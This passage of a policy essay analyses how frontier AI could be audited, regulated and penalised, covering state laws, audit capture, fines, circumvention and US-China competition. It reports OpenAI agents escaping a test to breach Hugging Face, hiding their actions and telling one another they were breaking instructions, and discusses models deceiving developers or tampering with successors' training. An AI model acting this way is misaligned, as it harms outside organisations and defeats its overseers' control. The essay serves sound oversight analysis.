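In finance, private firms audit the accounts, a private non-profit body writes the accounting standards, and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the system. Ball would divide the supervision of AI in a similar way. Private organisations would check whether companies follow their own safety plans, help develop technical standards, and report to federal agencies on matters such as automated research. He prefers private bodies because governments struggle to recruit experts and buy technology, and he doubts anyone could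 do this work without using AI extensively. Verification could begin without a new law if insurers refused to cover laboratories that had not passed it.

His argument about recruitment is persuasive. The comparison with accounting is weaker, for two reasons. First, accountants have detailed rules on what counts as income, but there are no agreed rules for what counts as a safe self-improvement loop. Second, a bad financial audit has consequences because lenders and stock exchanges rely on the report, while a laboratory that failed an AI audit could carry on unless a law, licence or insurance contract prevented it.

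Financial auditing also failed badly before it improved. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, and it approved accounts that turned out to be fraudulent. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect auditors, funded by a levy on listed companies, and by barring auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The auditing system Ball admires therefore depends on substantial public regulation.

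He acknowledges most of the dangers himself. Verification could become a box-checking exercise, the industry could capture the verifiers, or the expense could keep out new companies. He also discloses a small stake in an AI insurance start-up, which would gain if insurers began to require verification.

### Illinois and the federal audit bill

Early drafts of SB 53 and of New York's similar RAISE Act required audits, but both states removed the requirement. Ball thought this was probably for the better, since the drafts left open who would do the audits and who would vouch for the auditors. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

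The industry has not treated the law as unreasonable. In June, while SB 315 was still a bill, OpenAI proposed building a federal framework from it and the California and New York laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI went further in September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules and promised to support state legislation until Congress passed them.

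The weakness of SB 315 for self-learning AI is its timetable. By some estimates that Hashim and colleagues report, AI could be training its successors autonomously before the first audit. Annual audits are also too infrequent for companies whose way of working can change within months. Cutting corners is still risky for a company, because an auditor can review the year's records and find out what happened, but by then it will be too late to stop it.

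The Great American AI Act would require audits twice a year by licensed "independent verification organizations". It would use roughly the same thresholds as SB 53, including $500 million in annual revenue. The draft would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If Congress passed it in early 2027 and the bar covered SB 315, Illinois could not require its first audit until 2030. That would be a reasonable exchange only if the federal auditors were ready by then. Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced a bill containing the draft's provisions on audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

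### Are there enough qualified auditors?

*The Auditor*, a post on the blog thesythesis.ai, argues that AI auditing has a problem that financial auditing lacks, because anyone skilled enough to check a frontier model is skilled enough to build one, so every qualified examiner either came from a laboratory or could get a job at one. The claim is too sweeping, because many people have the security and engineering skills to check access logs or shutdown drills. It is much closer to the truth for the hardest questions, such as whether a model is hiding an ability.

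METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 working weeks of staff time, mainly on a single question. Examining ten questions of that size twice a year at each of five companies would take about 60 auditors. According to the same blog, the Great American AI Act's funding for the scheme is $100 million a year, which would pay for 60 people even at laboratory salaries.

The shortage looks manageable if auditors only test a company's controls. Doing the company's reviewing for it would require far too many people, since reading every flagged transcript at a single company could take hundreds. The harder part is finding 60 people with the skills and no ties to the companies.

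### Who pays, and who gets captured

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Together, that averages at least $400 million a year, four times what the federal draft would provide for auditing the whole industry. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying for the evaluators directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

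This resembles Andersen's position at Enron. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published a month later, that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but a harsh report could still damage a valuable business relationship.

Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better but does not yet exist. If a public authority collected a levy from developers and chose each company's evaluator, a lenient report would no longer help an evaluator win its next contract. A levy in proportion to revenue would also be fairer to smaller firms than having each developer pay for its own auditors. Twelve auditors at $300,000 each would cost $3.6 million a year, which is 0.7% of revenue for a developer that has just crossed the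 $500 million threshold but less than 0.01% for one with revenue of $50 billion. Ball's average of under 0.1% for listed companies does not show this difference.

That partly answers another accusation of capture, which is about the rules themselves. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, says Amodei is using fear of AI to obtain strict regulation that only Anthropic could easily comply with (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). Karpf, by contrast, favours regulation in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), but he notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow down and questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Both objections are good reasons to keep the companies from writing the rules or choosing the inspectors, but not to do without inspectors. Exempting small developers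 meets much of Sacks's point about competition.

Inspectors can also come to favour the company without any payment. They eat lunch with the staff, come to share their assumptions, and may hope to work there one day. Rotating inspectors, as is done at nuclear plants, deals with the first two problems. For the third, the law could make inspectors wait, say, two years before joining a company they had examined. This would put off some applicants in a field that is short of them, so the authority would have to pay enough to compensate.

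Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, welcomes on-site inspectors but warns governments not to give companies a liability shield in return. Such a shield would worsen capture, because a company that could avoid lawsuits by passing an inspection would have even more reason to look for a lenient inspector.

### Secrets and the company's own data

Companies have legitimate secrets, since details of a dangerous ability could help an attacker and details of training could help a competitor. Anthropic's answer is to show these details to evaluators, who then publish their evidence and conclusions. That works only if somebody other than the company decides what to leave out. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, for example, and the public cannot tell whether all the missing evidence needed to stay secret. Khanna's agency, which would get the auditors' reports directly, could rule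 on each redaction. An evaluator who also works with a rival laboratory would need stricter rules, such as leaving all notes on the company's premises.

The objection about data is harder to answer, because an inspector who sees only what the company has collected may repeat the company's mistakes. Ziegler says that evaluators may need the model's instructions, tools, permissions and logs to judge a whole system, and that a serious risk may still appear only under a combination of conditions they never tested. Employee-like access helps, since evaluators can watch a model during training and talk to the people building it, but there are still no standards for what they may see.

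Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators focus on the developer's safety claims, try to verify or disprove them, and report publicly on the results. If a company claims that its monitors cover all internal use of a model, an evaluator can search the computing records instead of relying on the company's summary. Finding a single job that no monitor covered would disprove the claim. Apollo warns that these evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

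Staff are another source of information that managers don't control. An engineer may know that a log is incomplete when an inspector has no reason to suspect it. The Great American AI Act would protect whistleblowers across the industry, including at companies too small for its audit requirements. A resident inspector would also give staff someone on site to tell.

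## Detecting violations, assigning responsibility and setting penalties

An inspector's report has little effect unless an authority can prove a violation, establish who was responsible and impose a penalty that matters to them. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, is the most useful case to follow because it has reached a court.

### How the authorities find out

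KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face told the public on 16 July, and OpenAI did so on 21 July. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that OpenAI may have had no legal duty to disclose anything.

The main law that might have imposed one is California's SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety plan and follow it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The plan must cover models used only inside the company, including the risk that a model evades oversight. New York's version is the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and their fines apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

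| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened |
| Imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to |
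| Power to write detailed rules | Very limited | Yes, for an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The reporting deadlines start only when the company learns of an incident. Suppose a model breaks out and its developer takes 13 days to notice, about as long as OpenAI took. The report might reach New York on day 16 and California on day 28. A shorter deadline helps, but most of New York's delay in this example comes before the deadline starts.

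The definition of an incident is a bigger problem. The California, New York and Illinois laws share a definition with four categories. Three require actual harm, such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The laws define catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

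Arnold and Llerena thought the breach arguably met the testing condition, because OpenAI was measuring hacking skill and had not planned an attack on a real company. They were less sure it met the deception condition. The catastrophe condition looked hardest to meet, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Axios reported in September that the agents had done so and had acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions. Fortune (2026) had reported in August that OpenAI staff described the agents' message boards at a security conference. A company can't be expected to settle questions like these before it decides whether to report. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report when a model does something unexpected, shows advanced ability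 in a field such as hacking or biology, or gets past a safeguard, and a company could apply most of that test on the first day.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The proposal covers conduct that could break through another organisation's security and expose confidential information, which describes the Hugging Face breach well. But it would still not cover a model that tampered with its successor's training without leaving the company's own computers.

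Staff may notice such tampering before any authority does. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The protection covers only people whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains the training software and notices missing logs might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

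Neither state requires developers to keep training logs or old versions of a model. Developers must keep the unredacted text of published documents for five years, but that text would not help an investigator find out which update caused a model to misbehave.

California investigated the breach anyway, announcing a formal investigation in August and serving a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public. The suit also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI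 a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old legal claim against those who unreasonably endanger the public, and it does not depend on the definition of a critical safety incident.

*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations. If that is true, a right to enter the company and copy its logs would have saved time. Nearly four months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the lawsuit. But only better monitoring could have revealed the breach during the days when OpenAI itself had not noticed it.

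### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The accusation that OpenAI had broken SB 53 in February 2026 raised a different problem, which was how to interpret a company's own promises. OpenAI had classed GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project interpreted OpenAI's safety plan as requiring safeguards at that risk level against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and said OpenAI had not put them in place.

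OpenAI replied that the plan required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company called its wording ambiguous and admitted that it had only proxies for long-range independence, with no definitive test. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous.

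An inspector could have helped determine what the model could do by repeating OpenAI's tests or designing better ones. Settling what the plan meant required someone who could give a binding answer before the release. In California only a court can give one, and only after the attorney general sues. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. New York's office could write a rule requiring companies to state precisely when each safeguard applies.

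OpenAI's sincerity would not necessarily have protected it from liability under SB 53. The law excuses a misleading statement made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the plan.

Even if plans were interpreted perfectly, the standard would stay low, because a developer may weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, summed up the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The law would need minimum standards of its own, because stronger inspection powers would not make developers' plans any stricter.

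### Who is responsible when use changes a model?

Responsibility for a violation by a self-learning model can be harder to assign than responsibility for a safety plan, which has one author. Wilf-Townsend describes a case with three possible culprits. A developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry. Finally, an insurance agent uses the product for some time and unintentionally changes it until it discriminates illegally against clients.

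Suppose 1,000 agents use the product, one agent's copy overcharges 200 clients, and a court awards them $2 million.

If the agent alone is liable and has $100,000, the clients recover 5% of their loss. The agent probably had no way to test the model either. Holding the user liable makes more sense when the user deliberately retrains a model to break the law, though Wilf-Townsend warns that such users may be hard to find or unable to pay.

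The developer can pay and knows the most about the model. But it did not choose the insurance business as a market, and it may never have seen the agent's copy. If it had to pay for everything customers taught its models, it might forbid learning after sale, even where it does a lot of good.

The software company is better able to prevent the harm. It decided to sell a product that keeps learning, it should know insurance law, and it can compare all 1,000 copies. If an automatic monthly test for discrimination costs it $50,000 a year, that is $50 per agent. The same protection would cost $2 million if each agent had to hire a specialist for $2,000.

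A court could also divide the damages according to fault. This is the fairest method when good records exist, but without them the clients would have to prove how much each party contributed to a change that none of them noticed. The clients would be best protected if they could claim the full amount from either company and leave the two to settle their shares. The developer's share should depend on the controls it supplied, such as ways to limit what the model can learn and to restore earlier versions. A company that failed to keep the version history could have to prove that it did not cause the change.

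Existing laws do little to settle who should pay. The RAISE Act does not let injured people sue under it, and it preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else caused the harm. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system (enough to require a new assessment) will take on its provider's duties. That rule suits a software company that retrains a model on purpose, but it would be harsh on an agent who changed the model merely by using it.

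### Does the penalty exceed the gain?

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if *p* × *F* > *G*, where *p* is the chance that an authority detects and punishes the violation, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from breaking the rule. The table gives the largest gain that each of several penalties would deter a hypothetical company from pursuing, if the company has $50 billion in annual revenue and is worth $500 billion.

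| Penalty | 10% chance of punishment | 50% chance | Certain punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, first violation: $1 million | $100,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Kill Switch Act, defying an order for 30 days: $600 million | $60 million | $300 million | $600 million |
| 7% of revenue, the AI Act's highest rate: $3.5 billion | $350 million | $1.75 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Dissolution: $500 billion | $50 billion | $250 billion | $500 billion |

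The company in the table takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. If skipping a required risk assessment lets it launch a week earlier and earn an extra $50 million, it still gains $49 million after paying a $1 million fine, even if New York is certain to catch it. Better detection cannot make up for a fine smaller than the gain. A company may worry more about losing customers and its reputation than about the fine, but those losses depend on the public finding out.

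Both states considered larger fines. A California Legislature analysis records that amendments reduced SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million, and an earlier text of the New York law in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026) also caps fines at $10 million. A $10 million maximum would not deter the early launch either.

Fines for repeated violations could add up, however. New York would need to prove 18 violations to take the total above $50 million, and a product that updates every five hours releases 18 versions in under four days. If every version needed a published report, each version released without one would be a violation. But only a "substantially modified" version needs a report, and the developer's own plan describes how it decides what counts as substantial.

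The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act sets fines of up to $20 million a day for a company that defies an emergency order. Detection is almost certain, since the secretary would know if the model was still running. Yet the company in the table has revenue of about $137 million a day. If the order would stop all its sales, it could defy the order, pay the maximum fine and still have $117 million a day left. For a company with revenue of $500 million a year, the same fine would be nearly 15 times daily revenue. Fines set as a share of revenue would treat the two more equally. The bill also allows the attorney general to ask a court for an order, which executives would find harder to ignore than a fine.

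For other violations, such as failing to maintain a working shutdown mechanism, the maximum fine is $2 million a day. A missing mechanism may go unnoticed until an emergency. Suppose a company saves $50 million by neglecting it for a year, and the chance of discovery is 5%. Even at the maximum rate, the expected fine is $36.5 million, which is less than the company saves. If stronger inspection powers, such as the power to run unannounced drills, raised the chance of discovery to 10%, the expected fine would be $73 million, which is more than the company saves.

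The Sanders–Casar bill goes much further. A person who violates or tries to get around its bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sen. Bernie Sanders compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which, according to MeriTalk, means forcing it to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business.

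The threat of dissolution may be a weak deterrent, because a government may hesitate to close a company whose models run in hospitals and banks. If the chance of detection is 10%, and the chance that a court then orders dissolution is 1%, a company worth $500 billion faces an expected loss of $500 million. The threat may also make a company that has already broken the rules more secretive, because confessing could lead to its dissolution. A court needs milder options, including reduced penalties for a company that stops the violation and reports itself.

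Shareholders pay a company's fines, but a manager would serve a prison sentence personally, so the threat of prison should influence the people who decide whether to start a forbidden project. However, prosecutors would have to prove what a particular person knew. If an AI system selected and adopted the forbidden change, they might find nobody who clearly decided to make it. Requiring a named executive to approve the limits of every self-improvement run would give prosecutors someone to question.

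The formula fits deliberate violations better than accidents. OpenAI did not profit from the attack on Hugging Face, so there was no gain to cancel. For accidents, a penalty can instead influence spending on prevention. If better containment costs $10 million and would eliminate a 5% chance of an accident that leads to a penalty, the penalty must exceed $200 million to make the spending worthwhile. If an accident is severe enough, a penalty afterwards does little good.

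### Staying just below the trigger

A company may find it cheaper to redesign its work so that the law does not apply. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) call this "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They divide it into attempts to escape the EU's AI Act altogether, to qualify for an exemption, and to move into a category with lighter duties.

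Their historical examples make the idea plausible. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified. For AI, they expect companies to add a "human veneer", a person who nominally makes the decision but tends to accept the machine's advice. They concede that the Act was too new for much evidence of avoidance, so their taxonomy lists places to look for it but does not measure how common it is.

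A company that runs a self-improvement loop could, for example, have an engineer approve each change in seven seconds, move what the system learns from the weights into stored notes, or describe the whole project as scientific research, which the AI Act exempts when research is a system's sole purpose.

SB 53 already counts later training toward its compute threshold, so a developer cannot stay below it by splitting training into stages. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, the combined total crosses the threshold. The law also counts the revenue of affiliates, so moving the work to a small subsidiary does not help. But if a separate customer adds the last 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the law does not include them in the total.

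Better powers could deal with much of this. A regulator that can write rules could close a gap within months, and one that can read approval records could tell a nominal approval from a real decision. A general ban on circumvention, like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, also helps, because lawyers cannot list every trick in advance. Tax authorities use similar rules to disregard arrangements made mainly to avoid tax. But such a broad ban is a poor basis for a twenty-year prison sentence, because people need to know beforehand which conduct is a crime. It is better suited to fines and licence conditions.

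### Moving the work abroad

The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Selling a model there would bring it under the law even if the developer trained it in another country. The AI Act similarly covers a foreign system if people use its output in the EU.

This hold weakens when the company has nothing to sell yet. It could run a self-improvement loop abroad for a year, use each model only to build the next, and bring home the last one. A regulator could require a record of how the company built that model, and refuse permission if the record was missing or showed work that would have been illegal at home. This requirement would deter companies that need the home market, but it would come too late to stop a dangerous loop and would not affect a developer that never planned to sell there.

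More investigators would help only a little. The Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security investigate outside the United States "consistent with applicable law", so a foreign government would often have to cooperate. Checks on computing hardware could reveal some of the work, but they also depend on agreements with other countries.

### Released weights

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and retrain it. Outside researchers can then study the model, and small firms can adapt it without paying for access or sending their data to the developer. These are good reasons to allow publication of most models, but when a model could learn to do something dangerous, publication removes nearly every form of control that supervisors rely on.

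Even a large model can fit on a portable drive. Suppose 1,000 people download it and an authority later orders them to delete it. If 990 obey, ten copies remain. Their owners can make more copies, retrain them to remove the developer's safeguards, or let them learn continuously, without reporting to anyone. An inspector at the developer's office would not detect any of this activity.

The Kill Switch Act was plainly written for hosted models. It covers companies that offer a system through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and it is unclear whether a downloadable file would count. When updating the definitions each year, the secretary would have to consider how developers make weights available, and could perhaps include downloads. But whatever the daily fine, a developer still couldn't switch off a copy running on someone else's computer.

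SB 53 comes closer, because its definition of deployment includes making a model available for modification or copying. A large developer must therefore publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the time it releases the model. The timing is right, but the law gives the state no power to refuse the release. A strict regime would have to approve or refuse a model before publication, and test more than the model as released. Examiners could spend a fixed budget trying to retrain it, perhaps removing its safeguards and adding specialist data, and refuse permission if the result was too dangerous.

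They would still learn only what was possible with their budget and that year's methods. Someone might find a cheaper way to retrain the model two years later, by which time nobody could withdraw it. Holding the publisher liable for foreseeable misuse would encourage caution, and the law could require hosting sites and cloud providers to remove versions known to be dangerous. Neither measure would remove copies already held on private hardware.

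The decision may also belong to another country. The Next Web reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, warned in August that open models, many of them Chinese, were only months behind the most advanced closed models. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that warning because it competes with free models. Still, an American or European authority that refused permission to a domestic developer could not stop a foreign developer from publishing a similar model for everyone to download.

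## Would strict rules hand the lead to competitors?

A country can forbid its own companies to publish a dangerous model or run a self-improvement loop, but it usually can't stop a company elsewhere. The competitiveness objection is that strict rules therefore slow down the companies that obey them while their rivals carry on at full speed, that the lead those companies lose matters for the country's security or wealth, and that losing it would do more harm than the rules would prevent. The objection fails if any of these claims is false, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

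The answer also depends on who the competitor is. If one company slows down voluntarily, the others can overtake it. A law passed by Congress would apply to both OpenAI and Anthropic, so neither would fall behind the other. The objection to a national law is therefore mostly about foreign rivals, which in practice means China.

### What rules cost the companies that obey them

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that an average high-risk system would cost about €170,000 to supply. Meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000, and checking compliance another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these additions equal between 5% and 9% of the supply cost.

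A company without a quality-management system would pay far more. A study for the Commission estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it about €71,400 a year. A start-up that sells a single system would spend more on this than it earns from the sale, while a company that sells 100 systems would spend less than 2% of the price of each on the set-up. These are forecasts, and companies have not yet had to follow the high-risk rules, so the real costs could be quite different.

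Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied how Europe's data-protection law affected 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. They found that the law led about a third of the apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the apps that left may have been the intrusive ones the law was meant to remove. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can tell which of the apps that were never made would have been useful.

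Medical devices are a closer comparison, because their makers need permission before they can sell. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first high-risk device of a new type spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than later ones. Small firms were less likely to be first. But the technical newness of a device explained little of the delay, and approval times fell once the regulator had published objective guidelines. Part of the burden of strict regulation therefore comes from uncertainty about what the regulator wants. Companies faced a lot of this uncertainty in June 2026, when the US government restricted models without publishing any criteria.

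The largest AI companies can easily afford compliance staff, so they would worry more about lost time. In November 2026 Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effects of the wait using a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works. By this estimate, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying voluntarily, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept to it throughout.

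Anthropic has also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. The delay is so much shorter than the postponement because research continues during the six weeks, so the run can start with better methods. A waiting period, by contrast, interrupts the loop itself with every generation.

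These figures are medians from very wide ranges, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland also wants a much longer slowdown, and a low estimate helps make that case. Still, the figures suggest that a strict rule on self-improvement could delay the leading companies by months rather than years.

### Would Chinese companies keep going at full speed?

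The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. These figures come from a United Nations scientific panel, as reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). If American companies used a fifth of their share for automated research, that would equal China's entire share. American export controls, which have restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, are meant to preserve this advantage.

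The gap between the models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. Lehane warned that it was only months, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described open models as closing it. A country with a fifth of the computing power can stay close because a follower knows which methods worked and can skip the failed experiments.

A competitor may also use distillation, which means sending a stronger model many thousands of questions and training its own model to reproduce the replies. American companies disagree about how to treat this. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a July letter from 235 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, that defended distillation as a widely used technique and warned policymakers against confusing it with misappropriation. Anthropic didn't sign, and three days later it called for a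 crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". Both sides have commercial reasons for their views, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to companies that train models.

Distillation weakens the claim that rivals would keep advancing just as fast if American developers slowed down. If Chinese developers learn partly from American models, slower American releases would give them weaker models to learn from. They could catch up with a leader that had stopped, but copying alone would not put them ahead. Distillation also makes a lead less valuable, because every public release helps the followers. A company could avoid this by racing ahead and keeping its best model private, but outsiders would be least able to supervise it.

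China has its own binding rules. It began regulating recommendation algorithms in 2022 and synthetic media in early 2023. Since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Chinese developers have come within months of the frontier under these rules. This suggests that checks before release need not ruin an industry.

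However, the rules focus heavily on what a service tells the public, including about politics. They also exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore run a self-improvement loop on unreleased models without breaking the rules. European law leaves much the same gap, but Americans fear losing the lead to China rather than Europe. The objection is right that nothing in these measures would make Chinese companies slow down automated research, which is the activity a strict regime would restrict most.

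### How much of the lead would a delay use up?

Suppose the United States leads China by eight months, which is only a guess. A rule that delayed American developers by two months would still leave them six months ahead, but a one-year delay would lose them the lead unless China slowed down too.

Amodei should have been clearer about how a slowdown would preserve the American lead. He argued in his September essay that even an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordinated pacing could provide that time without sacrificing the lead. If Chinese models are only months behind, both claims can be true only if China also slows down or the lead grows. He favours keeping the export controls, which might widen the lead, but they would have to work much better than they have so far to provide a year or two.

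Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same problem. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a domestic slowdown can't be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would restart the research and go as slowly as possible without losing. So although he wants a long pause, he accepts part of the competitiveness objection.

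The lead also has to be worth more than the safety the country gives up to keep it. Suppose a two-month delay raises the chance that a rival gets there first from 10% to 13%, and lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 3%. The delay is worthwhile if losing the lead would be less than two-thirds as bad as the catastrophe. If the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by only half a percentage point, losing the lead must be less than a sixth as bad. Nobody has reliable figures for these probabilities or harms, but the example shows that anyone making this objection has to estimate both how bad losing the lead would be and how much the rule would raise the chance of losing it. People who make it publicly usually estimate only the first.

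Amodei values the lead because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. This is a serious concern, because a government with much better cyberweapons than its neighbours could do them great harm. But a lead protects a country only if the country controls its own AI systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company, in July, and a bigger American lead would not have helped it.

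Axios reports that about 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that a record third of American wealth is in those shares. A slowdown could therefore cause large losses even if China never caught up. That is a good reason to announce rules early and phase them in, but a weaker reason to let companies run unsafe loops, because a serious accident could also make those shares fall.

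### When racing is a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would be better off if they both held back, but each does better by going ahead, whatever the other does. The table shows two AI developers, each deciding whether to wait for better safeguards. The first number in each cell is company A's payoff, and higher numbers are better.

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
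| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by waiting. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by waiting. A therefore races either way. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they would have gotten 3 each if both had waited.

A law can change this by penalizing racing. If racing always brings a penalty worth 2 units, A gets 2 instead of 4 when it races alone, and −1 instead of 1 when both race, so waiting is better whatever B does. If the authority catches only half of all violations, the expected penalty falls to 1, which only cancels the gain from racing, so the penalty must be more than 2. Common rules can thus relieve the pressure on companies that would prefer to be careful.

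Restraint can also be stable without a penalty if the companies believe that winning the race would be dangerous for the winner. Suppose A expects a hastily built system to damage its own business, so that racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4. A now prefers to wait if B waits, but still prefers to race if B races. If *p* is the chance that B waits, waiting is worth 3*p* to A on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so waiting is better when *p* is above one half. The companies then need good evidence about what the others are doing more than they need punishment, and outside inspectors could supply that evidence.

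Cooperation is usually easier when the parties deal with each other repeatedly, because each can later punish the other for cheating. Self-improving AI weakens that effect, because a company that expects one successful self-improvement loop to give it a permanent lead has little reason to fear retaliation from its rivals.

The companies' behaviour has fitted the first version of the game quite well. In 2023 Anthropic promised to halt development of systems it could not make safe. In February 2026, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026), it revised its safety policy and would no longer commit to unilaterally delaying potentially dangerous research if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If a company founded on safety won't make that promise, a regime that relies on voluntary restraint is unlikely to last. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small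 counterexample. By Lifland's estimates, it sets the company back only a few weeks, so it shows that a company will accept a small setback alone but is little evidence that it would accept a large one.

A national law removes this dilemma between companies in one country, but its penalty doesn't apply to laboratories abroad. Between countries, the payoffs in the table stay the same unless governments reach an agreement and each can check that the others comply.

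### Pacing the Frontier

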